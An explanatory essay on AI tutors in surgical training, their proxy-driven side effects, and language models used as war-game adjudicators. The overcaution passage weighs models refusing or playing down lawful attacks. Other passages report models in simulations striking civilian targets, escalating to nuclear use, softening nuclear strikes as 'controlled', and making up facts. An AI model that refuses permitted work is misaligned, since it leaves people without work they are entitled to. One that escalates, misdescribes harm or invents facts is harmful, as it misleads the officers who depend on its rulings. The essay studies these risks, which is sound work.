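*AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023) examined how students' performance changed on measures that the tutor did not teach. The data came from a randomised trial in which 23 students attempted an operation five times with the tutor's feedback and another 23 did so without feedback. Fourteen neurosurgeons had performed the same operation, and "expert level" meant within one standard deviation of their average. The researchers excluded 90 measures taken while students were suctioning blood, because the amount of bleeding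 varied too much. They compared students' first and fifth attempts on the other 180.

As a group, the tutored students reached expert level on what they had been taught. All 23 passed the safety step, but only 14 passed the movement step, according to the trial's original report, Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues' *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (2022). Another 52 measures changed among the tutored students but not among the controls.

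Some side effects were welcome. The tutored students removed less healthy brain tissue and reached expert level on this measure, while the controls did more damage as they practised. The tutored students also applied steadier force with the forceps.

The AI tutoring also had unwanted side effects. The tutored students' dominant hand slowed down, although the feedback on acceleration concerned the other hand. By the fifth attempt, it was moving 6.5 millimetres per second more slowly than the controls' dominant hand, a large gap given that the surgeons averaged 13.5. The controls, who received no teaching, got faster at removing the tumour, but the tutored students did not improve significantly and finished further below expert level. The final difference between the two groups was about a third of the surgeons' average removal rate.

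### Why working toward a proxy has side effects

A measure can distinguish experts from novices without being what makes them expert. An experienced surgeon's forceps may accelerate gently because the surgeon knows where to move them next, but a student can produce the same gentle acceleration by doing everything slowly. The measure's correlation with expertise can therefore weaken once people try to improve their scores, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

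A simplified model shows how it could happen here. Suppose a student can improve in two ways. One is to gain skill, x, which makes the operation both safer and more efficient. The other is to slow down by an amount y, which makes it safer but less efficient. Then

safety = x + y

efficiency = x − ky

where k is how much efficiency each unit of slowing costs. If the tutor scores only safety, a unit of slowing earns as much credit as a unit of skill. Students can slow down at once, but surgical skill takes years to develop. With only five short attempts, even a conscientious student might raise the score mostly by slowing down.

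The form of the feedback may have made this more likely. Students who used too much force or acceleration were told afterward to use less. Fazlollahi and colleagues suggest that such one-way advice leads students to cut back overall, and further with each attempt, when they may have needed to be gentler only at particular moments.

It is less clear why the dominant hand slowed. Fazlollahi and colleagues speculate that concentrating on one hand changes how the brain controls the other. A simpler reason may be that a student who moves the forceps gently and has to keep the aspirator close to them can't move the aspirator very fast. Students could also have picked up other good habits from the short videos of experts and novices in the tutor's feedback, but as the researchers point out, watching experts would not explain why students became less like the experts.

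### How much could be chance?

Fazlollahi and colleagues tested 180 measures and counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If nothing had really changed, about nine measures would still have counted as significant. They did not adjust for the number of tests because doing so might have hidden important effects.

In the tutored group, 62 measures changed, far more than nine. Ten of those also changed among the controls, which leaves the 52. The speed and acceleration of the same hand tend to rise and fall together, so one change in a student's behaviour can affect many measures, and the 52 changes are not 52 separate side effects. False alarms can cluster for the same reason.

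The count has another weakness, because a change that is significant in one group but not in the other does not prove that the groups differ. For the most important measures, however, Fazlollahi and colleagues also compared the two groups directly after training. Their published margins of error allow a rough check against a very strict threshold of 5% divided by 180. The slower hand movements and slower tumour removal would both meet it. The reduction in damage to healthy tissue would not, although chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in 1,200 trials. The tutor's drawbacks are therefore at least as well established as its main benefit.

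Experts who watched videos of the students, without knowing how each had trained, did not seem to see a problem. They gave the tutored group significantly higher marks than the controls for overall performance, respect for tissue and economy of movement. The tutored group's average across the whole rating scale was also higher, 4.63 out of 7 against 3.86, but the difference was not quite significant.

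These ratings contradict the measurements less directly than they seem to. Economy of movement means wasting few movements, which a slow operator can also do. More importantly, the experts rated a longer, more realistic operation that students performed after the five practice attempts. The slowing may not have carried over to that operation, or the experts may have found it acceptable in exchange for better control. All the training took place in one session, so the study can't show whether the side effects lasted.

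The researchers could find the side effects only because the simulator recorded a lot of data that the tutor didn't use. Most AI systems that train people in conversation have no comparable data. An agency that scores recruits' calming phrases, or officers' speech on body-camera recordings, would need a separate measure that isn't used in training to learn what else had changed.

### Is "slower but safer" a fault?

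The same model can help answer this. Let w be the importance of efficiency relative to safety. Then

competence = safety + w × efficiency = (1 + w)x + (1 − wk)y

Gaining skill always helps. Slowing down helps if wk is less than one and does harm if it is more than one. Whether the students got better or worse therefore depends partly on w, which is a judgement about what matters in an operation. None of the tutor's four measures depended on how much tumour the student removed, so for tumour removal the feedback in effect set w to zero.

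Surgeons could reasonably disagree about the right value. Near a part of the brain that controls speech, a surgeon might accept slower progress to reduce damage. If any remaining tumour is likely to grow back, leaving some behind could be worse. The practice operation lasted at most five minutes, so students who worked slowly could not catch up. A real surgeon could take longer, though that has its own risks.

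It may also be sensible for beginners to learn to be careful before they learn to be fast. The students in the trial had not begun clinical training, and few teachers would want them to hurry. Fazlollahi and colleagues call for long-term studies of whether this kind of tutoring gives beginners more realistic goals or delays their mastery of the operation.

So the slowing may be defensible, but nobody had decided in advance that the trade-off was worthwhile. The designers deliberately put safety before movement, but they did not specify how much tumour removal a student should give up for a given reduction in damage. The support vector machine couldn't supply that figure either, because it only identified measures that separate surgeons from novices. Fazlollahi and colleagues conclude that experts should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of such side effects before accepting a tutor for formal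 training.

Police and military training systems could contain similar trade-offs. A de-escalation system that scored officers only on how calm the suspect became might teach them to delay a warning that a bystander needed. Their scores would improve, and the agency might never learn that it had put calming the suspect ahead of warning the bystander.

### Would a human instructor do better?

The analysis of side effects compared the AI tutor with no teaching. It left out the trial's third group, 24 students who had human instructors, so it can't show whether human teaching would have avoided the problem.

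Two senior neurosurgery residents (doctors training as neurosurgeons) taught the third group remotely, watching the students' screens and choosing feedback from a prepared list. The researchers compared the groups using another McGill system, the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS), which rates a student's expertise five times a second from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). The trial's main results favoured the AI tutor. After five attempts, its students averaged 0.14, compared with −0.62 for those with a human instructor and −0.56 for the controls. But the expert raters found no significant difference between the AI tutor's students and the instructors'.

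ICEMS calculated its score from 16 measures, including the four that the AI tutor taught. Fazlollahi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured the tutor, just as the raters' scale may have favoured the instructors, who taught everything on it. ICEMS also missed improvements that the raters saw in the instructors' students. The researchers think it may be less able to detect a well-organised plan for removing the tumour, which students may learn more readily from a surgeon. A school that relied on the score might drop the human teaching because the software did not detect its benefits.

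In *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2024) gave the human instructors a fairer chance. They randomly assigned 97 medical students to one of three kinds of teaching. Some had a neurosurgery resident teaching beside them. Others heard spoken instructions from ICEMS whenever their performance fell far enough from expert level for at least a second. The rest saw only their results after each attempt.

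On the fifth practice operation, the AI group scored 0.33 points higher than the instructors' students, but on the realistic operation that followed, the three groups' scores did not differ significantly. Expert raters gave the AI group 4.30 out of 7 and the instructors' students 4.11, which was also not a significant difference. These ratings are weak evidence, because the two raters' exact marks agreed hardly more often than they would by chance.

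Human teaching had side effects too. On some attempts, students taught by human instructors pressed harder with the forceps than they had at the start, and their risk of injuring healthy tissue rose. Yilmaz and colleagues point out that an instructor has little information about how much force a student is using, and may miss what one hand is doing while watching the other. Adding a human instructor therefore does not guarantee that someone will notice a problem.

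Speaking to students during the operation might prevent the general slowing that followed the earlier tutor's advice. But the trial reported results for the overall score and the five measures that ICEMS taught, not for hand speed or tumour removal. Yilmaz and colleagues warn that trainees may use the instruments correctly "without removing sufficient tumor", and that both ICEMS and the raters' scale focus more on handling instruments than on the result of the operation. They also suggest that the two kinds of score might be interchangeable because they were correlated, but the correlation was only 0.22, far too weak to justify replacing one with the other.

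### Combining the two

McGill's next trial, reported in Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (2025), let a human instructor use the AI's data. ICEMS monitored five measures for errors while 87 medical students practised the operation. One group heard the AI's instructions directly. In the second, a resident read out the AI's exact words whenever it detected an error. In the third, a resident received the same alerts but explained the problem in his own words.

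In the follow-up *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance*, Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues counted how many instructions each group received over four practice operations. Students received an instruction only when ICEMS detected an error, so fewer instructions meant fewer detected errors.

| Who gave the feedback | Students | Instructions during practice | Average score on the realistic operation |
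|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30 | 1,464 | −0.35 |
| Human using the AI's words | 29 | 1,183 | −0.32 |
| Human using his own words | 28 | 728 | −0.14 |

The third group scored significantly higher than the other two on the realistic operation. The first two groups scored almost the same, so having a person deliver the message was apparently not enough. The third group seems to have benefited from the instructor's freedom to tell each student how to correct a particular mistake.

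That conclusion depends on a single resident, who taught the whole third group and may have been a better teacher than the two who read from the script. In the last practice operation, which students performed without feedback, the groups' overall scores did not differ significantly, although the third group had lower risks of bleeding and injury than the AI group. The third group also reported more negative emotions, such as frustration, than the AI group, and found the material more demanding. The main outcome was again the ICEMS score, with no independent raters to check it.

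Davidovic and colleagues list the six instructions in the AI's script. Five are for reducing something, such as bleeding, force or the distance between the instruments. Only one is for increasing something, the force students apply with the forceps when they use too little. The three groups did not differ significantly in the force they used with the forceps. Davidovic and colleagues suggest that hearing both "more" and "less" may have helped all the students find the right amount, and that similar two-way advice could help with the other measures.

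The follow-up measured the students' technique by healthy tissue removed, blood lost, force and the gap between the instruments, and lower numbers mostly counted as better. A student who kept the two instruments together and barely touched the tumour could do well on all of these. Nothing suggests that the students did this, but the follow-up did not measure how much tumour they removed or how fast their dominant hand moved, so it can't show whether a human instructor corrects the side effects the earlier tutor produced.

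A surgeon who sees a student working too timidly would plausibly say so, but in this trial the instructor spoke only when the AI had detected an error in one of its five measures. If working slowly did not trigger an alert, he could not correct it. Human instructors are more likely to catch a proxy's side effects if they can also speak when the software has found nothing wrong.

Giglio and colleagues summarise another McGill trial, in which AI feedback improved students' performance when it followed human instruction. They recommend that experts first explain the purpose of the operation and use the AI's error data in later sessions. Students also seem to want both. In the 2022 trial, 22 of the 23 who had used the AI tutor said they would prefer to learn from both AI and expert teaching. Fazlollahi, then a medical student, told McGill Reporter in *Assessing unintended consequences in AI-based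 neurosurgical training* that mastery would still require some apprenticeship with an expert.

### What the combined trials can settle

Two recent reviews pooled these trials with others and found that neither AI tutors nor human instructors were reliably better. In June 2026, Hanna, Gad and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*) combined four studies, three of them from McGill. The AI groups had a small average advantage on the ICEMS score, but it could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared when the reviewers left out the 2022 trial.

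Expert raters favoured the AI groups by 0.20 points on a seven-point scale. But about 80% of the weight in that three-study estimate came from a Taiwanese study of stitching skills that Hanna and colleagues judged to have a high risk of bias. That study added an AI system to teaching by experts, so it did not test whether AI could replace them. When Hanna and colleagues left out any one of the three studies, the difference was no longer significant. They recommend combining AI with human teaching, but say this approach needs rigorous testing too.

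*Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* (Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from three trials with 281 students. In one of these, from outside McGill, Sun and colleagues reported that raters gave students with an AI tutor 3.90 and those with a human tutor 4.20, a difference that was not significant. Hanna and colleagues' review found that AI tutors caused more unnecessary mental effort, while Shah and colleagues' review found slightly less mental effort overall with AI.

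Beginners seem to learn the rated skills about equally well from an AI tutor or a human instructor, which offers some reassurance to a school choosing between them. But both reviews pooled ICEMS scores and raters' marks, which, as Yilmaz and colleagues noted, focus on how students handle the instruments. Two kinds of teaching could produce the same average scores but give students different ideas of how much tumour is acceptable to leave behind. More trials with the same outcomes would make the averages more precise but would not reveal any such difference.

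### Rankings, streaks and humiliation

Trainees can also learn from a score how their profession treats people who make mistakes. In *Will Medical Schools Train AI Tutors to Teach by Humiliation?*, a short paper published in March, Irfan and Sirvent (2026) argue that AI tutors could pick up humiliation, one of medicine's worst teaching habits. The paper does not show that any AI tutor does this.

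Teaching by humiliation means using public shaming or belittlement to make students perform. Irfan and Sirvent cite research showing that it is common in medical training and that some students struggle to recognise it as mistreatment. They argue that if developers train AI tutors on the habits and results of medical schools, the tutors may reproduce the way doctors teach as well as the facts they teach. If frightened students answer faster or score higher on the next test, the data could make humiliation look effective.

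An AI tutor could shame students without insulting them. Irfan and Sirvent point to streaks, punitive hints and leaderboards that rank students against each other. A system that adjusts its feedback to maximise the time students spend on it might favour these features because they keep students practising. Time spent is then a proxy for learning, just as gentle acceleration was a proxy for surgical skill. Students might practise more but learn mainly how to avoid looking foolish.

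They also imagine a senior doctor asking an AI, in front of the whole team, whether a trainee's diagnosis is right. The humiliation would come from how the doctor used the system, so a kinder tone from the software would not prevent it. Students might cram with a chatbot the night before to avoid being singled out, then forget much of what they had memorised.

If this happened, it could affect patients. Irfan and Sirvent note that medicine already struggles to create places where people can report errors and admit uncertainty without penalty. A student who loses rank for every wrong answer has a reason to hide doubt, and might keep hiding it on a ward, where colleagues need to know about it.

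AI tutors may not make things worse, because they can let students fail in private, which is one of the main attractions of simulated patients. The McGill trials offer a little mixed evidence on how tutoring feels. In the 2022 trial, students with human instructors felt more relieved and relaxed during training than those with the AI tutor, but in Giglio and colleagues' trial, students whose instructor used his own words reported more negative emotions than the AI group. Neither trial tested public rankings or whether students became less willing to admit mistakes.

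Irfan and Sirvent want researchers to study how humiliation affects learning, mental health and professional identity, and to test alternatives. They also want teachers to stop humiliating students, partly so that AI systems have less of it to learn from. For the tutors, they recommend feedback that helps students reflect on their errors, and progress reports that students can see without being publicly compared with others. A medical school could follow the last recommendation by switching off the leaderboard in its existing software.

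## Which rules of engagement do language models bring to military training?

A score measures how well trainees did in a war game, but the adjudicator decides what happened. If a staff plans to shell a bridge in a town, the adjudicator decides whether the bridge falls, how many townspeople die and whether headquarters objects. Officers who play many games may learn from these rulings what force achieves and what harm and opposition it causes, and what they learn may not match their rules of engagement.

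US military colleges have begun to use language models for part of this training. Researchers have more evidence on how the models choose between force and restraint than on what officers learn from them. The models' choices depend heavily on the model and the design of the game.

### Two Army colleges

The Command and General Staff College in Kansas teaches mid-career Army officers to plan operations. On 12 November 2025, 32 of its students wargamed a campaign against a major power in the Indo-Pacific, with a language model as adjudicator. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, written by two of the instructors and four of the students and published in Small Wars Journal, describes how the game worked.

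The organisers gave the model the exercise scenario, military doctrine, descriptions of enemy forces and tables for calculating missile hits. In each turn, students entered their units' tasks and locations in a spreadsheet. The model returned a ruling of 800 to 1,200 words on battle damage, the units' new positions, remaining supplies and what the staff had discovered about the enemy. The officers then conferred for 60 to 90 seconds, corrected the ruling if they thought it unrealistic and went on to the next turn.

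The officers using AI finished nine turns in under three hours, while groups working without it finished one or two. They had to correct the model repeatedly because it underestimated enemy missile fire and their own losses. Most people need about four minutes to read 1,000 words, so unless the officers had studied a ruling before they conferred, they probably caught only its more obvious errors.

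The article argues that AI-enabled war games "must become the default method" in all the college's planning exercises from the academic year 2026–27. There is no public sign that the college adopted this proposal, and *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (Delaporte, 2026) still quoted it as a recommendation in June. Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2026) describes the college as a place where students can experiment with such tools, and reports a test that used Claude, a commercial model, instead of the military's own systems. The US military news service DVIDS reports that students in the college's exchange exercise with German officers still gathered around acetate-covered maps.

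The Army War College in Pennsylvania, which teaches more senior officers, gave its models less authority. In academic year 2026, a few seminars there played a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan (U.S. Army War College, 2026). The students wrote plans for both sides. A language model looked for points where the plans collided and recommended an outcome, then wrote a timeline of events and an intelligence report. If the plans led to a large battle, the faculty decided who won and the model filled in the losses. Instructors also had to remove facts the model had made up.

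Language models and other AI systems may soon do more of these jobs. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports plans for Marines and other service members to fight an AI-controlled enemy in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. A tool that includes a language model will help them review their games afterward. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that a senior Air Force official said on 30 November that AI would transform war games in the coming years.

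### How an adjudicator teaches

In the early 19th century, Prussian officers used charts and tables to decide the outcomes of their war games. The tables were so burdensome that later versions let an experienced umpire decide instead. A player who loses a battalion can look up the reason in a table or argue with an umpire. A language model acting as umpire can also generate an explanation if asked, but it may not reflect how the model reached the ruling.

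Suppose a staff can strike an enemy headquarters now, with an 80% chance of success and 30 expected civilian deaths. If it waits for the surrounding streets to empty, the chance of success falls to 65% and the expected deaths to five. Let V be the value of success and w the cost of one civilian death, measured in the same units. Then

value of striking now = 0.80V − 30w

value of waiting = 0.65V − 5w

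Waiting is better if w is more than 0.006V, or in other words if each death counts for more than 0.6% of the value of the mission. (This kind of weighing applies only to incidental harm from attacks on military targets, because the principle of distinction rules out attacks on civilians themselves.)

The adjudicator influences every number in this comparison. If its rulings always leave out civilian deaths, w is in effect zero and striking now always looks better. The same could happen if the rulings report deaths but give them no consequences, such as an angry ally or an order to stop. An adjudicator can also discourage restraint by letting the enemy escape whenever the staff waits.

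War College faculty let the model choose its own criteria for judging plans in the first games. It looked at how plans balanced risk against decisiveness, how well they combined different kinds of forces, and how they involved allies and other countries. The War College notes that these criteria generally match its curriculum, but none directly concerns civilian harm. The model's reports described the civilian population as part of the setting. A sample damage report on landings at Taichung's seaport and airport lists Chinese losses and no civilian ones. The staff college's article credits the War College with "ethical adjudication", but the War College's account mentions no ethical criterion. The War College suggests that future instructors could give the model a list of what to look for, and they could include civilian harm.

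The wording of a prompt can also change who wins. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes another staff college experiment, in which the organisers told the model to be an impartial adjudicator. When the staff described every friendly action in detail, the rulings consistently favoured friendly forces. The staff then ran two copies of the model side by side, gave one of them only the main effort and key tasks, and found its rulings far more realistic. The article suggests that too much detail had constrained the model's reasoning, but the longer prompt may have contained more about what friendly forces were doing well. In either case, officers who got the favourable rulings could learn that describing a plan in more detail makes it more likely to succeed.

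In one turn of that experiment, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down an enemy force of more than five. The model's ruling left the battalion with 75% of its combat power and the enemy with 40%, which the staff thought too optimistic. When they asked for an explanation, the model cited the battalion's air support and artillery, which they had assumed would make little difference. They reran the turn with weaker support, and the battalion's remaining strength fell to between 55% and 70%.

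The article concludes that the original ruling was sound. The reruns show that the model treated fire support consistently, but nobody compared the 75% with the results of real battles. If the figure was realistic, the officers corrected a mistaken assumption about artillery; otherwise, they learned to expect an outnumbered attack to go well and to distrust their doubts about it.

The choice of model may matter as much as the prompt. The War College's seminars began with a government system that kept freezing, so they switched to commercial ones, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Many seminars relied on an instructor's personal subscription, so the instructor's choice of subscription could determine which company's model helped to judge the war.

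### What models choose

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) offers the most direct test of how models treat the law of war. Drinkall ran 90 simulations of an air conflict among six unnamed nations, all played by the same model. In each of 14 turns, every nation chose up to three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets such as a bridge or power station, which serve both civilians and the military.

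| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 all chose strikes that appear to violate the principle of distinction. Llama 3.1 did so in significantly more simulations than the other two, but chance could explain the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, depending on the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

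These percentages make civilian strikes look more common than they were. Six nations taking three actions in each of 14 turns would take 252 actions, and choosing them at random would produce about 42 civilian strikes. The models clearly avoided civilian targets, but not reliably, and the law prohibits even an occasional strike on a refugee camp.

Drinkall also used past conflicts to estimate how many civilians each kind of strike would kill. The average for strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. An adjudicator or adviser that drifted this way might seem careful in a short trial but become less careful during a long exercise. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression. The study had no human players, so it can't show whether officers given the same options would have done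 better.

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues at Stanford compared language models with national security experts in a scenario about a crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. A trainee who practised against such a model might come to believe that all enemies think alike. The models tested are now several generations old.

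Payne's own study had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, all but the one GPT-5.2 played against itself. In 76% of games, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Only three games ended in all-out nuclear war, and in two of those a simulated accident had turned a lesser move by GPT-5.2 into a full attack.

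Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The models de-escalated by using less violence. Their mildest move was to return to their starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

Payne's results also show how an opponent can teach officers whether restraint works. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly held back and lost all four it played against other models. Its opponents had detected that they could escalate safely. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. A human who held back against the same opponents would probably have lost too, and might have concluded that restraint encourages attack. Threats did not work well either, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves. Payne warns that the deadlines came with particular scenarios,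 so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

A larger and more recent test found much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a country should do in 76 crises. The options were no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended either threatening or using nuclear weapons.

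The answers were inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, changing only the order of the options, and got the same answer all five times for 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. If an adjudicator were this inconsistent, two groups of officers could submit the same plan and learn opposite lessons.

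The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may be appropriate, because some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. But officers who train against a model will learn what to expect from the country it plays, and they may not know whether the model's behaviour comes from that country's doctrine or from a stereotype.

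Newer models have replaced the ones Drinkall tested, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released successors to their models in the other two studies. Even the benchmark, which appeared in August 2026, did not cover these companies' current models. A college can't assume that newer models are either more or less restrained than the ones tested.

### How much depends on the game

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in nine of its 14 appearances in Payne's games, but recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its benchmark answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a long game offers many chances to use a weapon. The benchmark also required only a single decision, with no opponent to react to it, while Payne's games had a rival that kept taking territory, and every game produced a winner.

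Some of the aggression may also have come from the wording of the prompts. Payne's instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and some scenarios included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again". The models repeated such phrases when they explained why they were escalating. An instructor who writes a similar brief for an AI opponent will probably get an aggressive one.

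A small experiment suggests that a single instruction can be enough to make AI players escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, both played by AI. When the players set their own goals, they found ways to avoid war, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's had to pick from a menu, and League and Dawson accept that they don't know which difference mattered. If the objective did, that is a problem for military colleges, because most exercises give the enemy one.

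Panda and Reddie (2026) offer a different explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They point out that published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. A model trained on these texts would learn the threats but not the doubts that leaders keep private. Payne suspects that later training adds some restraint, because human raters reward answers that avoid harm, but that a deadline can override it. No experiment has yet separated the effects of the texts, the later training and the design of the game.

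Panda and Reddie's main criticism is that war games exist to draw out and examine human judgement, so a game between language models provides evidence about the models and very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. This is a good reason not to treat Payne's 95% as a forecast, and Payne does not present it as one. The criticism matters less in training, where the model's behaviour is part of what the human players experience. An officer whose AI opponent never makes a concession gets practice against an unyielding enemy, whether or not real leaders behave like that.

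They would rather use AI to write scenarios, suggest how an enemy might respond, help adjudicators judge whether an unusual move is plausible, and analyse debriefing notes. They think none of this requires a model to simulate human strategic judgement, but suggesting an enemy's response is hard without some view of how people behave in war. A model that only assists could therefore still bring a leaning toward escalation into a game, though a human adjudicator could overrule it.

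*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article by Leo Keay on the website of the British defence institute RUSI, responds to the King's College London research that includes Payne's study. Keay finds that research's scenarios too abstract and uses more concrete ones, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. He gives the model doctrine, historical cases and findings from earlier war games, and requires it to weigh escalation against restraint. Over hundreds of runs, nuclear use tended to occur when one side was about to lose the conventional war, and it usually stayed limited. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining.

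Keay gives no percentages and does not name the model, so his results can't be compared directly with Payne's. Even limited use is nuclear use, and officers who saw it in game after game might come to regard it as a normal stage of a losing war. But if the reading material and instructions caused the difference, instructors have more control over a model's conduct than Payne's figures suggest. They could give an adjudicator the rules of engagement for the exercise and require it to check every strike against them. The staff college does not list such rules among the material it loaded into its model, although the scenario or the doctrine may have contained some.

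### Too little force

A model can also be too reluctant to use force. Because of its training or its developer's usage terms, it might refuse to plan a lawful attack, or it might play down the results of one. An officer training to defend a town could then learn to hesitate when both the law and the mission call for action.

Outright refusals seem to be rare, at least in multiple-choice tests. In Jensen and colleagues' study, GLM-4.7 gave the most invalid answers of any model but refused only five of about 47,600 requests. Refusals may be more common in real exercises, because writing a detailed plan for an air strike is harder than picking an option from a list.

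In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 kept predicting that its opponents would hold back, and it kept choosing mild responses while it lost territory. If it played the enemy in a training game, officers could win by pushing harder each turn, and so might learn to be aggressive. Officers may also learn never to pause if their opponent punishes every pause.

An adjudicator can also make war look less destructive than it is. The staff college's model underestimated enemy missile fire, and the officers had to correct it. A model's wording can have a similar effect. On the last turn of one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes and described them as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". Some of that wording reflects the principle of distinction, which is worth teaching. But officers who read many reports in this style could come to think of a nuclear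 strike as a moderate step.

Tests that check only for unlawful violence would miss these faults. Drinkall discusses a study by Mavi and colleagues that measured how often models refused orders to attack unlawful targets. A model that refused every order would get a perfect score on such a test. To catch excessive reluctance, a college would also need to give the model lawful orders, including some where holding back would lead to deaths.

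### From the model's conduct to the officer's

Officers who see an opponent bomb a hospital in training may learn to do the same, but they may also be disgusted or learn to protect hospitals better, particularly if an instructor discusses the strike afterward. Learning to protect hospitals is harder if the adjudicator lets the strike succeed without penalty. Drinkall, Payne, and Jensen and colleagues studied only models, so their results can't show how officers would react.

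The closest evidence comes from two exercises at the Army War College in July 2025, which Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe in *AI Command and Staff*. In one, a team planning a Pacific campaign asked Donovan, a system built on GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan ignored limits on resources, and the players took half an hour to notice. Even then, one of them defended it because "the machine said it was okay". Wilcox and Metcalf believe the first suggestion had anchored the team's thinking.

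In the other exercise, Army strategists at the start of their training worked out a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they evidently did not accept that much force as appropriate. But no group worked without AI, and the students might have proposed something even milder if they had never seen the recommendation. They also left Taiwan out of their proposals, an omission that the human facilitator noticed but Donovan's responses never mentioned.

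Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and the two cases suggest different conclusions. The player who deferred to Donovan did so on a question of resources, where people might expect a machine to give the better answer. Officers may be more willing to trust their own judgement about force, although people in other experiments adopted an AI's opinions on matters such as the death penalty.

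Officers who regularly correct a model may also learn to distrust it. Regina Ebell, a captain who helped build the staff college's adjudicator, said in Hauck's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (2026) that her most valuable lesson was not to accept the first answer. But she had spent much more time refining the model than most students would, and officers who are sceptical about missile tables might not question what a ruling leaves out.

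None of these exercises tested officers' judgement before and after the games. Nobody asked officers, for example, how many civilian deaths they would accept to destroy a headquarters, or when they would offer an enemy a way out. The staff college counted turns, risks and alternative plans, and senior observers judged the plans comparable to those of an experienced headquarters. Officers could do well on all these measures while becoming either more or less careful with civilians' lives.

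The adjudicator's leanings would matter more if war games affected careers. In October, Wargaming Weekly (2026) listed AI's use in war games that evaluate officers among its top stories in *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 16)*. A retired Army major who commented on the War College's account wants experts, assisted by AI, to judge officers' performance in such games, and wants that performance to count heavily toward promotion.

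## How would a wrong objective show in the trainees?

If an AI trainer rewards something other than what an agency wants, trainees may show it in several ways, which the agency could look for by testing their judgement before and after the course. Each sign can also have an innocent cause. Researchers at McGill have seen one of these signs in medical students taught by an AI tutor, though in their surgical technique rather than their professional norms. The others are mostly guesses based on what happens with scoring systems, biased assistants and human trainers. The examples below are invented unless a source is named.

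### Scores and thresholds

The clearest sign is that the trainer's own scores rise while a held-out measure, one that the trainer neither scores nor gives feedback on, stays flat or falls. Suppose recruits' de-escalation scores climb from 60 to 85 during a course, but actors who don't know the scores find the recruits no easier to talk to. The recruits may have learned more about how they are scored than about how to deal with people. At McGill, held-out measures showed that students' hands had slowed.

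Scores on the held-out measure could stay flat even if the training objective is right, because the measure is too crude to detect real progress or covers a different skill. An agency could check whether the measure separates experienced officers from beginners. If it doesn't, a flat result is weak evidence of a wrong objective.

A trainer's own rating can also show less benefit than an independent measure does. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports a six-month randomised trial of Truleo, software that rates officers' professionalism from transcripts of body-camera recordings. In both Arizona departments, officers with Truleo were more likely to earn its "high professionalism" rating, but chance could explain the difference. Use of force fell significantly in one department, although the combined result for both was sensitive to corrections for multiple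 comparisons. Anyone who looked only at Truleo's rating could have missed this possible benefit.

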